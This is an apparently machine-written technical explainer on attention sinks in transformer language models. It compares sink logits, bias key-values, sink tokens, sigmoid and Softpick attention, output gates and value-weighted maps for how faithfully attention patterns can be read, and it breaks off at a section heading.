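# How explicit or removed attention sinks change the interpretability of attention patterns

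## Attention weights, attention sinks and what a pattern is taken to show

An attention sink is a position in a transformer's input that receives a large share of the attention from many other positions, regardless of which token is there. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and they use attention to move information from one part of a text to another. Attention assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every pair of positions, and people who study how these models reach their answers often read the table of weights as a record of which words the model used. Sinks make this reading less reliable because, in many language models, most of the weight falls on the first token, which is often just a start-of-text marker, and the vector that comes from that token is close to zero. Model builders now have several ways to give unused attention a separate place to go,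 or to train models in which sinks barely form, and either change alters what the table shows.

### From tokens to a head's output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its output to the stream. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that mix information between positions, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for studying their patterns.

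At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

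Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that generates text from left to right cannot attend to later tokens. The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern, or map, with one row per query token and one column per key token. The head multiplies $o_i$ by another matrix, which is the same for every position, and adds the result to the residual stream.

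A head's output therefore depends on its queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, and on its values, which determine what that information is. A heat map of $A$ shows only where the information comes from.

### Why a row must sum to one

The softmax denominator makes the weights in each row sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so subtracting 10 from every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. A head therefore cannot lower all its weights at once. MIT Han Lab's August 2025 post *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* quotes Evan Miller's description of the result as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed."

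Suppose a head links the object of a verb to the verb, and the current token is a comma. The head has nothing to add, but its attention weights must still sum to one. If it spreads them evenly, it adds an average of the value vectors across the whole text to the comma's position. If it puts all the weight on a token whose value vector is nearly zero, it adds almost nothing, and training can find this solution without anyone designing it.

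Something similar appeared in BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole passage at once. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also found that, from layer 5 on, the model's loss depended very little on attention to the separator. They guessed that the separator served as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing.

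The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Xiao and colleagues encountered the phenomenon when a method for saving memory on long texts failed. The method stores keys and values for only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept just the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the last 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning. Their explanation is that every later token can attend to the first ones, so training turns those into sinks more easily than any others.

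### Measuring a sink

The usual measure has two steps. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, first average the weight that position $k$ receives in one head, over all the queries that can attend to it in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

They then count the share of the model's heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and acknowledge that no principle determines the right threshold. A head that spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold. On this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) still uses the same formula.

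The number of heads counted as sinks depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.8, Barbero and colleagues counted 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. They also measured the share of attention, rather than of heads, and report that almost 80% of the larger model's attention goes to the start-of-text token in a typical prompt. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses no threshold. It scores each head by its average weight, then averages those scores over each layer.

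The share of heads with sinks also depends on the input. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens and still found sinks in 91% of heads, which is good evidence that sinks do not depend on meaning. When they repeated a single token 64 times, the figure fell to zero, because all positions then have the same internal state and attention disperses among them. A low figure can therefore come from the text as well as from the architecture, so a comparison between models needs the same inputs.

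Attention sinks can also occur away from the first position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, reports that the first position received the most attention less than 0.1% of the time. Measuring only the first token's share of attention in that model would therefore miss the sinks.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attention sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hold that a sink must both receive high attention and carry little information. Defining sinks by attention alone is safer for judging interpretability methods, because it leaves open what a sink contributes, including whether it is informative.

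### A worked example

Suppose one query in one head attends to three positions, with weights of 0.90 on the sink, 0.07 on token A and 0.03 on token B. Their value vectors have norms (lengths) of 0.02, 1 and 2 respectively. Each position contributes its weight times its value vector, so the size of the contribution is the weight times the norm.

| Position | Attention weight | Value norm | Size of contribution | Share of the three sizes |
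|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 12% |
| Token A | 0.07 | 1 | 0.070 | 47% |
| Token B | 0.03 | 2 | 0.060 | 41% |

The sink has 90% of the weight in the raw map but makes about 12% of the contribution. The raw map also exaggerates the difference between A and B, since A has more than twice B's weight but their contributions are nearly equal. Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rest does not fix this, because A would then have 70% of the weight and B 30%, while their shares of the contribution without the sink are 54% and 46%.

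Real heads can look much like this one. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average of the others. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. In their example, the start-of-text token has the smallest value norm and the apostrophe has the largest.

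The sink's weight of 0.90 still matters. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when the sink's value is near zero, the weight left for other tokens, 0.10 in this example, scales the head's output. If the sink's weight fell to 0.50 and A and B kept their proportions, their contributions would grow fivefold, to 0.35 and 0.30. Removing the sink entirely would multiply them by ten. This also helps explain the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw when they dropped the first tokens. Doing so removed a large part of the softmax denominator, which shifted the weights on all other tokens far from their normal range.

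Value vectors have directions as well as lengths, and the table does not show the directions. If A's and B's pointed in exactly opposite directions, their contributions would partly cancel, leaving 0.01, less than the sink's 0.018. The sink's value vector also has to be checked, since it may not be small. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value norm can dominate a head's output at many positions. If the sink in the example had a value norm of 1, its share would rise to 87% with the attention map unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sinks with small and large value norms in vision transformers, and both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in the map.

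### What researchers use patterns for

The simplest way to use attention weights is to plot them for a sentence and look at which words connect. Clark and colleagues justified this by calling attention "naturally interpretable", since a weight measures how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. With a strong sink, most of the weight falls in one bright column of the plot.

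After looking at attention patterns, it is easy to start naming heads by what they attend to. Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a small classifier that picks, for every word, the other word with the most attention. One head found the noun that a determiner belongs to 94% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing the next word. Another found the verb for a direct object 87% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the word at the best fixed offset. They excluded BERT's special tokens from the choice, but reported that this made little difference for most heads. A name based on this test describes where a head attends when it attends to a word, but not how often it does so or how much it then contributes.

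The most ambitious use is to trace a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The standard case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models built from attention layers alone. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. If the token is new, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. The head's pattern shows only half the mechanism, because an earlier head must first write into each position which token came just before it. The induction head needs this information to find its target, and a reader who looked at the two heads' maps separately would probably miss the connection.

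Elhage and colleagues also record all the attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in a second. In their attention-only models, this makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens, so one can add up the contributions of the paths from token to prediction. This method does not explain the patterns themselves.

### Readable and faithful maps

An attention map is readable if a person can see a pattern in it, and faithful if that pattern matches what affects the output. This distinction follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper argues that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.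 It treats a heat map as a claim that some inputs matter more than others. One can test this claim by erasing the highest-ranked inputs and checking whether the prediction changes.

In practice, attention weights can have one of the two properties without the other. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people compared trained with untrained attention weights in a sentiment model. They preferred the trained weights in 35% of comparisons and the untrained in 18%, and the rest were draws. But the trained weights were a worse guide to the single most influential word than a random ordering. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that randomly shuffling a model's attention weights often barely changed its output, although the weights behaved better in simple models that only average their input words.

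Sinks make the problem worse, because removing one nearly always makes an attention map easier to read. In models that process both images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that removing a sink among the image tokens shifts its attention to the text sink rather than to the object in question. The map changes but the answers stay nearly the same, so the parts of the map that changed were a poor guide to what produced the answers.

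Attention maps still have some value. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies, so they propose judging how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. By that standard, the raw map in the worked example shows routing exactly but badly misrepresents how much each token contributes.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would give each head an explicit way to do nothing, such as the learned number per head that MIT Han Lab describes in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so that the weights on real tokens are more informative. Others would keep the model as it is and scale each weight by the size of its value vector. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) credits this correction with reducing the attention to special tokens, but not with making most of the important heads interpretable. Still others doubt that even a clean attention map can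 show what a model used, and would rather change or remove a component and measure the effect on the output.

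## The case for giving attention heads an explicit way to do nothing

The bright first column of an attention map looks the same whether the head is idle or reading something from that position. Changing the architecture could remove this ambiguity by giving unused attention a place of its own, with no value vector. Every weight on a real token would then multiply a value that the head adds to the residual stream. A token with almost no weight would contribute almost nothing, unless its value vector was exceptionally long, and the sum of a row's weights on real tokens would show how active the head was.

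An explicit place for unused attention also makes that attention easier to discount, because its location is known in advance. In an ordinary model, researchers must first find the sinks, and Gu and colleagues note that some form on full stops and line breaks, which vary from model to model and have no fixed position.

Model builders have other reasons to adopt these designs, including more stable training and less degradation when they store a model's numbers at low precision. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 among the models with a learned sink in the softmax, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among those with a gate on each head's output. People who study these models will therefore encounter the new attention maps whether or not they accept the argument, and how they should read a map depends on the model's design.

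### A learned sink logit

The gpt-oss design adds one learned number per head, the sink logit $s$, to the softmax denominator. With $\ell_{ij}$ for the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, the weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{k \le i} \exp(\ell_{ik})}$$

Suppose tokens A and B from the worked example have scores of 1.95 and 1.10, and the head's sink logit is 4.50. The exponentials of these are about 7, 3 and 90. If the start-of-text token now has a very low score, A still gets a weight of 7/100 and B still gets 3/100. But the bright first column is gone, and the row sums to 0.10 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.90 measures how inactive the head is at this position.

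This shortfall is easy to miss in a plot. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), gpt-oss puts the sink logit through the softmax with the other scores, then discards the sink's probability without rescaling the rest. A plot of the remaining columns doesn't show the sink, so one has to add up each row to find the shortfall. Plotting software that rescales each row to sum to 1 would erase it.

With a sink logit, the overall level of the scores also matters. Subtracting 10 from every score changes nothing under ordinary softmax, but here it would reduce the row's sum from 0.10 to about 0.000005, because the sink logit stays the same. A head can therefore switch itself off by lowering all its scores at once.

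Softmax-plus-one, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, is the special case $s = 0$. The sink's exponential is then 1, so the same scores would give A a weight of 0.64 and B a weight of 0.27, with a shortfall of only 0.09. To bring the weights back to 0.07 and 0.03, the head would have to lower its scores to about −2.55 and −3.40. A learned $s$ lets a head be idle by default and respond only to high scores.

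How much does the sink logit add to what a map shows? Write $Z$ for the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores. Multiplying and dividing by $Z$ splits the new weight into two factors:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + \exp(s)} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{Z} \cdot \sigma(\ln Z - s)$$

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a gate between 0 and 1, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. In the example $Z$ is 10, so the gate is 10/100, or 0.10. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence and notes that the gate does not change the tokens' relative ranking. With the scores held fixed, a sink logit therefore cannot correct a misleading order within a row, but it helps compare rows and heads by showing which rows were almost switched off.

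An ordinary sink with a near-zero value vector already has much of the same effect, because the weight it leaves for other tokens acts as the same kind of gate. A reader could delete the first column of an ordinary map, leave the other weights unchanged, and get the same row of 0.07 and 0.03. The explicit version makes the sink's contribution exactly zero by construction, so readers don't have to check each head, and they can again interpret attention to the first token as attention to content.

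The better argument for an explicit sink is that it changes what the model learns. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, queries in an ordinary model have to point towards the first token's key to keep its weight high, while the other keys have to stay away from that key. This leaves less room for distinguishing among real tokens. Two-dimensional projections of queries and keys from long texts show two separate clusters in ordinary models and a more even spread in models with a sink logit or a gate. If this explanation is right, an explicit sink would make the weights on real tokens more selective as well as easier to see. But the models also differ in size and training, so the projections cannot show that the sink caused the difference.

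A model with a sink logit can still develop an attention sink at the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds start-of-text sinks in gpt-oss-20B, which has such a logit, particularly in the middle layers.

### Biases with a key and a value

A second design gives each head an extra key $k_*$ and value $v_*$, which are learned parameters and do not come from any token. The bias competes for attention like another position:

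$$A_{i*} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_*/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_*/\sqrt{d}) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(\ell_{im})}, \qquad o_i = A_{i*} v_* + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The attention map gains a column, and each row sums to 1 only if that column is included. Unlike a sink logit, the bias has a score that depends on the query, so a head can learn to do nothing for certain kinds of token. The bias can also add a multiple of $v_*$ to the head's output, and if $v_*$ is of ordinary length, a map without the extra column could hide most of what the head did. Because $v_*$ is the same for every text, measuring its length once per head is enough to tell whether attention to the column adds almost nothing or adds a fixed vector.

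Gu and colleagues tested several versions of this design. They trained small language models with the LLaMA architecture and about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens of text. In the standard model, 18.18% of heads had a first-token sink, measured with a threshold of 0.3.

| Design | Heads with a sink on the bias or sink token | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
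|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink moved to the bias whenever the bias included a key. Adding only a value vector, which the head then outputs at every position, left the first-token sink almost unchanged. Setting the value to zero did not increase validation loss, which is good evidence that these small models had little use for a fixed nonzero vector there.

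The rise from 18% to about 73% is harder to interpret. Once the heads had an explicit place for unused attention, four times as many of them used it heavily. Many heads in the standard model may have been spreading unwanted attention over real tokens, in which case the new maps remove noise that deleting the first column would miss. Alternatively, the bias may have made inactivity easier to learn, so the heads now do less. Sink rates and losses alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first supports the claim that the new map is a better record of the same computation.

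Gu and colleagues also varied the length of the fixed value vector. At length zero, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the bias. This fell to 44.43% when the vector had a length of 5 in a single coordinate, and to 1.51% at a length of 20, while the first-token sink returned in 25.88% of heads. Validation loss barely changed. They attribute the shift to the model's difficulty in cancelling a long fixed vector, which leads it to use the first token as a sink again. Adding an extra column is therefore not enough to remove the first-token sink, because heads use the column as a sink only if it has almost no effect on the output.

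### Sink tokens

A sink token is an extra learned token in the input that passes through every layer like any other token. The attention formula stays the same. In the worked example, the row would still show 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, with the 0.90 on the sink token. The map is as full as before, but its largest column has a known meaning, and attention to the text's first word can be read normally.

A sink token has its own residual stream, but its value vector can depend on the text only if the token can attend to other tokens, as registers in vision transformers do. The token may then hold a summary of the input, and discounting its column in the attention pattern would throw away information. In a left-to-right model with the sink token in first place, the token can attend only to itself, so its value is the same for every input. Gu and colleagues therefore treat its keys and values as biases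 that the model computes from one learned embedding.

An attention mask can keep a sink token from collecting information from the text. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a sink token to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps and let every token attend in both directions. Without the added token, these models tend to use the masked positions as sinks, so the bright column in the attention map moves from step to step. The paper sets the sink token's scores for all other positions to $-\infty$ and lets every other token attend to it. Because the sink token attends only to itself, it takes in nothing from the text and acts as a fixed bias.

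Their measurements also show that not every sink is empty. In the diffusion model LLaDA, the value vectors of the existing sink tokens had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for normal tokens. In Dream, another diffusion model, the figures were 3.15 and 7.79. The sink vectors are shorter, but not close to zero. If the sink in the worked example had a value vector 0.31 times as long as token A's, the ratio in LLaDA, the sink would account for 68% of the contribution instead of 12%.

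The added token improved the models' test scores in most cases. At 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, rose from 35.21% to 48.91% in models that started from the weights of an ordinary language model. At 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 59.50% to 61.31%, while an output gate lowered it to 52.90%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adding new gate parameters to an already trained model makes it less stable. A sink token may therefore be a safer way than a gate to give an existing model cleaner attention maps.

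### Weights that need not sum to one

The designs so far keep softmax and give it somewhere to put the surplus. One can also remove the surplus by letting each weight stand on its own. In sigmoid attention without normalisation, the weight is simply

$$A_{ij} = \sigma(\ell_{ij})$$

Tokens A and B would get weights of 0.07 and 0.03 if their scores were about −2.59 and −3.48, and the head would not need a third position. If both tokens mattered, both could have a weight of 0.90, and the row would sum to 1.80. Raising A's score has no effect on B's weight. This best matches what people often assume about a heat map, that each cell describes one pair of tokens. But an idle row is faint everywhere and never exactly zero, and faint weights can add up. A thousand tokens with a weight of 0.001 each have the same total weight as one token with a weight of 1.

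In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, this change reduced the sink rate from 18.18% to 0.44% and slightly improved the validation loss, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but divided each row by its sum, sinks returned in 30.24% of heads. These two models differ only in the division, so the comparison is the paper's clearest evidence that normalisation causes sinks. At 1 billion parameters, the same change reduced the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% but slightly worsened the loss, from 3.07 to 3.10.

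The sink rates for unnormalised attention come from proxy scores. Gu and colleagues rescaled each row of weights to sum to 1 so that the threshold of 0.3 meant the same thing in both models. This is a fair way to count sinks, but it counts a row of near-zero weights as much as a row of strong ones. The proxy scores therefore lose the information the new design reveals about how active a head is, so the original weights are better for interpreting the model.

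Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, combined rectification, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a looser kind of normalisation:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{\ell_{ij}} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_{k \le i} |e^{\ell_{ik}} - 1|}$$

A token with a score of zero or less gets a weight of exactly zero. If every score in the row is negative, all the weights are zero and the head adds nothing. Tokens with negative scores still count in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. Zuhri and colleagues also tried leaving these tokens out of the denominator. Sinks remained, and training went worse, probably because a head that output only zeros received no training signal that could make it active again.

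The denominator makes the size of a Softpick weight hard to interpret. Suppose tokens A and B have scores of 0.53 and 0.26, which give numerators of about 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose also that nine irrelevant tokens have very negative scores, each of which adds almost 1 to the denominator. A and B then get weights of 0.07 and 0.03, as in the running example. With 99 irrelevant tokens instead of nine, they get 0.007 and 0.003. The scores of A and B are unchanged, but the head looks ten times less active in the map. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that this effect weakens retrieval from long texts.

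Softpick was compared with softmax by training matched pairs of models from scratch. At 340 million parameters, Softpick reduced the sink rate from 63.41% to zero, and 99.34% of the entries in its attention maps were exactly zero. At 1.8 billion, it reduced the sink rate from 14.96% to zero, with 95.63% exact zeros. The smaller Softpick model performed about as well as the softmax model of the same size. The larger one was clearly worse, with a per-word perplexity of 17.87 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.10 for softmax, and lower scores on every test. Its cleaner attention maps may therefore reveal little about how the stronger softmax model works.

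### Output gates

An output gate leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute the gate from the residual stream at the query's position:

$$o'_i = g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i W)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream vector at position $i$, $W$ is a learned matrix for that head, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate can be one number for the whole head or one for each coordinate of its output. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the single-number version, notes that the gate controls only how strongly each head contributes and leaves the mask and softmax normalisation unchanged.

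Every row in the map of a gated head therefore still sums to 1, even when the gate is nearly closed. Suppose the head in the worked example no longer needs a sink and gives A a weight of 0.70 and B a weight of 0.30, while its gate is 0.10. It adds the same vector as a head with weights of 0.07 and 0.03 and no gate. The map shows A and B receiving all the attention but doesn't show that the head is nearly off.

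A gated attention map can be more misleading than an ordinary one. In an ordinary map, a bright first column is a sign that the head is probably idle, but a closed gate doesn't show up in the map. When the gate is near zero, changing the attention weights hardly changes the output, so training has little effect on where that row's attention goes, and the pattern is less likely to be meaningful. The row could show a clear link between two words even though the model never uses that link.

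If the gate is a single number, multiplying the attention row by it corrects the row. If the gate has one number per coordinate, no single factor works, because the gate may pass most of one token's value vector and block most of another's. Token $j$ then contributes $A_{ij}(g_i \odot v_j)$, so calculating its contribution requires the value vectors as well as the gate.

The gate did remove most of the sink. Qiu and colleagues compared versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, after training each on 400 billion tokens. The average first-token share fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 it fell from 83% to 4%. Perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. They also tried several weaker gates:

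| Gate | Mean gate value | First-token share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One number per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads in a layer | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before attention | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Learned but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row has the same inputs as the best one and still improves perplexity, but its value can never go below 0.5, and the sink stays almost as strong as in the model without a gate. The sink seems to disappear only when the gate can serve the same function, which requires that each head can be switched almost off for a particular query. This supports the idea that ordinary sinks are largely a way for heads to do nothing.

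The raw attention map can also mislead because it leaves out the gate. The mean gate value is 0.116, so the gate removes nearly 90% of a head's output on average, and the amount varies across heads and positions. The low first-token share makes it easier to see which real tokens compete for attention. However, the information about what the head added is now in the gate values instead of the first column, and a standard heat map does not show them.

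### What the tests measured

Zuhri and colleagues also compared several designs using the same 340-million-parameter configuration. They stopped training early, at 10,000 steps, because sinks had already formed in the softmax model by then.

| Design | Heads with a first-token sink | Exact zeros in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 0.16% |
| Softmax-plus-one | 16.36% | 0.12% |
| Sink logit, as in gpt-oss | 8.78% | 0.05% |
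| Output gate | 2.00% | 0.73% |
| Rectified, but still normalised | 25.60% | 60.70% |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 92.74% |

Sparsity and the absence of sinks are separate properties of an attention map. A map in the rectified design can be mostly zeros and still have many sinks, while the gated design can remove nearly all the sinks and leave the map dense.

The sink rate is also not quite comparable across these designs, because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.3 on the absolute weight. If a head with a sink logit has rows that sum to 0.40 and gives the first token 60% of that, the first token's weight is 0.24. The head then doesn't count as having a sink, even though the first token still dominates every row. This arithmetic could explain some of the apparent improvement from a sink logit, but not the drop in sink rate under an output gate, because those rows still sum to 1.

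The papers' claims about the attention maps themselves rest on visual inspection. Zuhri and colleagues ran three texts through their models and describe the Softpick maps as "more legible". In one head, softmax put nearly all attention on the first token for all three texts. In the Softpick model, the map for the same head was blank for one text and highlighted a few specific tokens in the other two. Qiu and colleagues report that in the final layer the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens, and they suggest that gating filters out context irrelevant to the current query. These claims concern readability, and neither paper checks whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that affect the output.

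An artificial task gets closer to such a check because its correct computation is known. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) trained small models on sequences with a start token, one trigger at a random position and random content everywhere else. The model has to output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero at every other position. A faithful map should therefore show attention spread evenly over the content in the trigger's row and no attention in the other rows.

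Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must put almost all its attention on the start token whenever the trigger is absent. If a content token received substantial weight then, its value vector would have to be near zero to keep the output at zero. But the value vectors cannot be near zero, because they must carry the content when the trigger appears. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer, at some position where the trigger is absent. Attention with rectified scores and no normalisation can solve the task with no weight on the start token. The trained models behaved as predicted, and the rectified ones were as accurate as the softmax ones.

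This is strong evidence that normalisation can force a sink to exist, but weaker evidence that removing the sink makes an attention map more informative. In the one-layer softmax model, the proof implies that the content columns are almost empty in every idle row, so deleting the first column would leave the same blank rows that rectified attention produces. The task includes neither a head whose sink carries some information nor a head that is partly active, either of which would be a harder case.

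Zuhri and colleagues came closest to an intervention on a sink-free language model when they investigated why Softpick did badly at the larger size. They called a head dead if its largest output was below one millionth on at least 95% of tokens. By the end of training, 9.11% of heads in the smaller model and 20.90% in the larger one were dead. Setting those heads' outputs to zero on every token barely changed the larger model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 20.94 to 21.47. In the smaller model, perplexity rose from 26.47 to 65.42, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 37.01% to 19.02%.

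In the smaller model, some heads with almost entirely blank maps were important. They probably responded to rare tokens, at the 5% or fewer of positions where their maps were not blank, though Zuhri and colleagues did not test this. Their paper suggests that sparse maps make inactive heads easier to identify and safe to remove, but the smaller model's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that removal is safe. A blank row under Softpick shows that the head added nothing at that position. It is weak evidence of the head's importance over a larger body of text, which a sample of three passages could easily miss.

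These experiments do not include the test the argument most needs, and a literature search found no study that had run it on a sink-free language model. The test would take two models that differ only in their attention, erase the tokens that each model's attention map ranks highest, and measure whether the predictions change more in the model without sinks. Qiu and colleagues and Zuhri and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs. For the gated models, the test would have to cover the map multiplied by the gate as well as the raw map, since the raw map could fail just because it ranks tokens in rows where the gate switched the head off.

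## The case for keeping the model and weighting attention by value vectors

Interpreting a gated head's attention map requires multiplying it by the gate. An ordinary head's map needs a similar correction, because each token's contribution to the output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute the value vectors. On this view, the distortion comes from reading the weights alone, and correcting it doesn't require a new architecture.

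Retraining also changes the model under study. Someone who wants to know how Llama 3.1 reached an answer learns little from the clean attention maps of a different model. The different model may also be worse, as the larger Softpick model clearly was compared with its softmax counterpart. Weighting attention maps by value vectors leaves the original model and its outputs unchanged.

### Measuring what each token adds

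Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start by rewriting a head's output as a sum of one vector per token:

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that the head receives at position $j$. The matrix $W^V$ and the bias $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and the head's output matrix $W^O$ maps that value vector into the residual stream. Token $j$'s contribution is the length $\|A_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, which equals $A_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$ because attention weights are never negative.

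The output matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two value vectors of equal length may have different lengths in the residual stream. In the worked example, the norms of 0.02, 1 and 2 can stand for lengths after multiplication by this matrix.

If every token had the same $\|f(x)\|$, the correction would only rescale the map. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of these lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. So the correction is modest for most tokens but large enough for a few to change which token ranks highest.

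### BERT's separator token, measured again

Over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers goes to the separator token, and Clark and colleagues guessed that this was a way for a head to do nothing. The evidence counts against another explanation they also considered, that the separator gathers a summary of the text for other heads to read. More than 90% of the separator's own attention goes to itself and the other separator, so it takes in little from the words.

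*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported the same imbalance in models fine-tuned for particular tasks. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation, but those weights were negligible compared with those on special tokens. The paper attributed the striped attention maps to pre-training rather than to linguistic reasoning about the task.

A large weight on the separator doesn't by itself make a head inactive. It does so only if the separator's vector is short, which nobody had measured. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the separator, the marker at the start of the input, and punctuation generally contributed little despite their large weights. They also computed the rank correlation between $A_{ij}$ and $\|f(x_j)\|$ for each type of token, pooled over all heads:

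| Token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

When the separator receives more attention, its vector tends to be shorter, so the attention weight and vector length largely cancel. This is good evidence for the no-op reading, and it came from an unmodified model. For ordinary words, attention weight is almost unrelated to vector length.

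Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models, used attention to match each English word with its German source, and measured the error rate against human reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The end-of-sentence token had received heavy attention but had a short vector, much like the separator token in BERT.

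Those matches paired German words with the English word the model was taking as input. When the researchers paired them with the word the model was about to produce, the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0%. A large contribution shows that a layer is adding something, but not what it adds. Agreement with human alignments is also stronger evidence that a map is readable than that it is faithful.

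### When deleting the sink's column is safe

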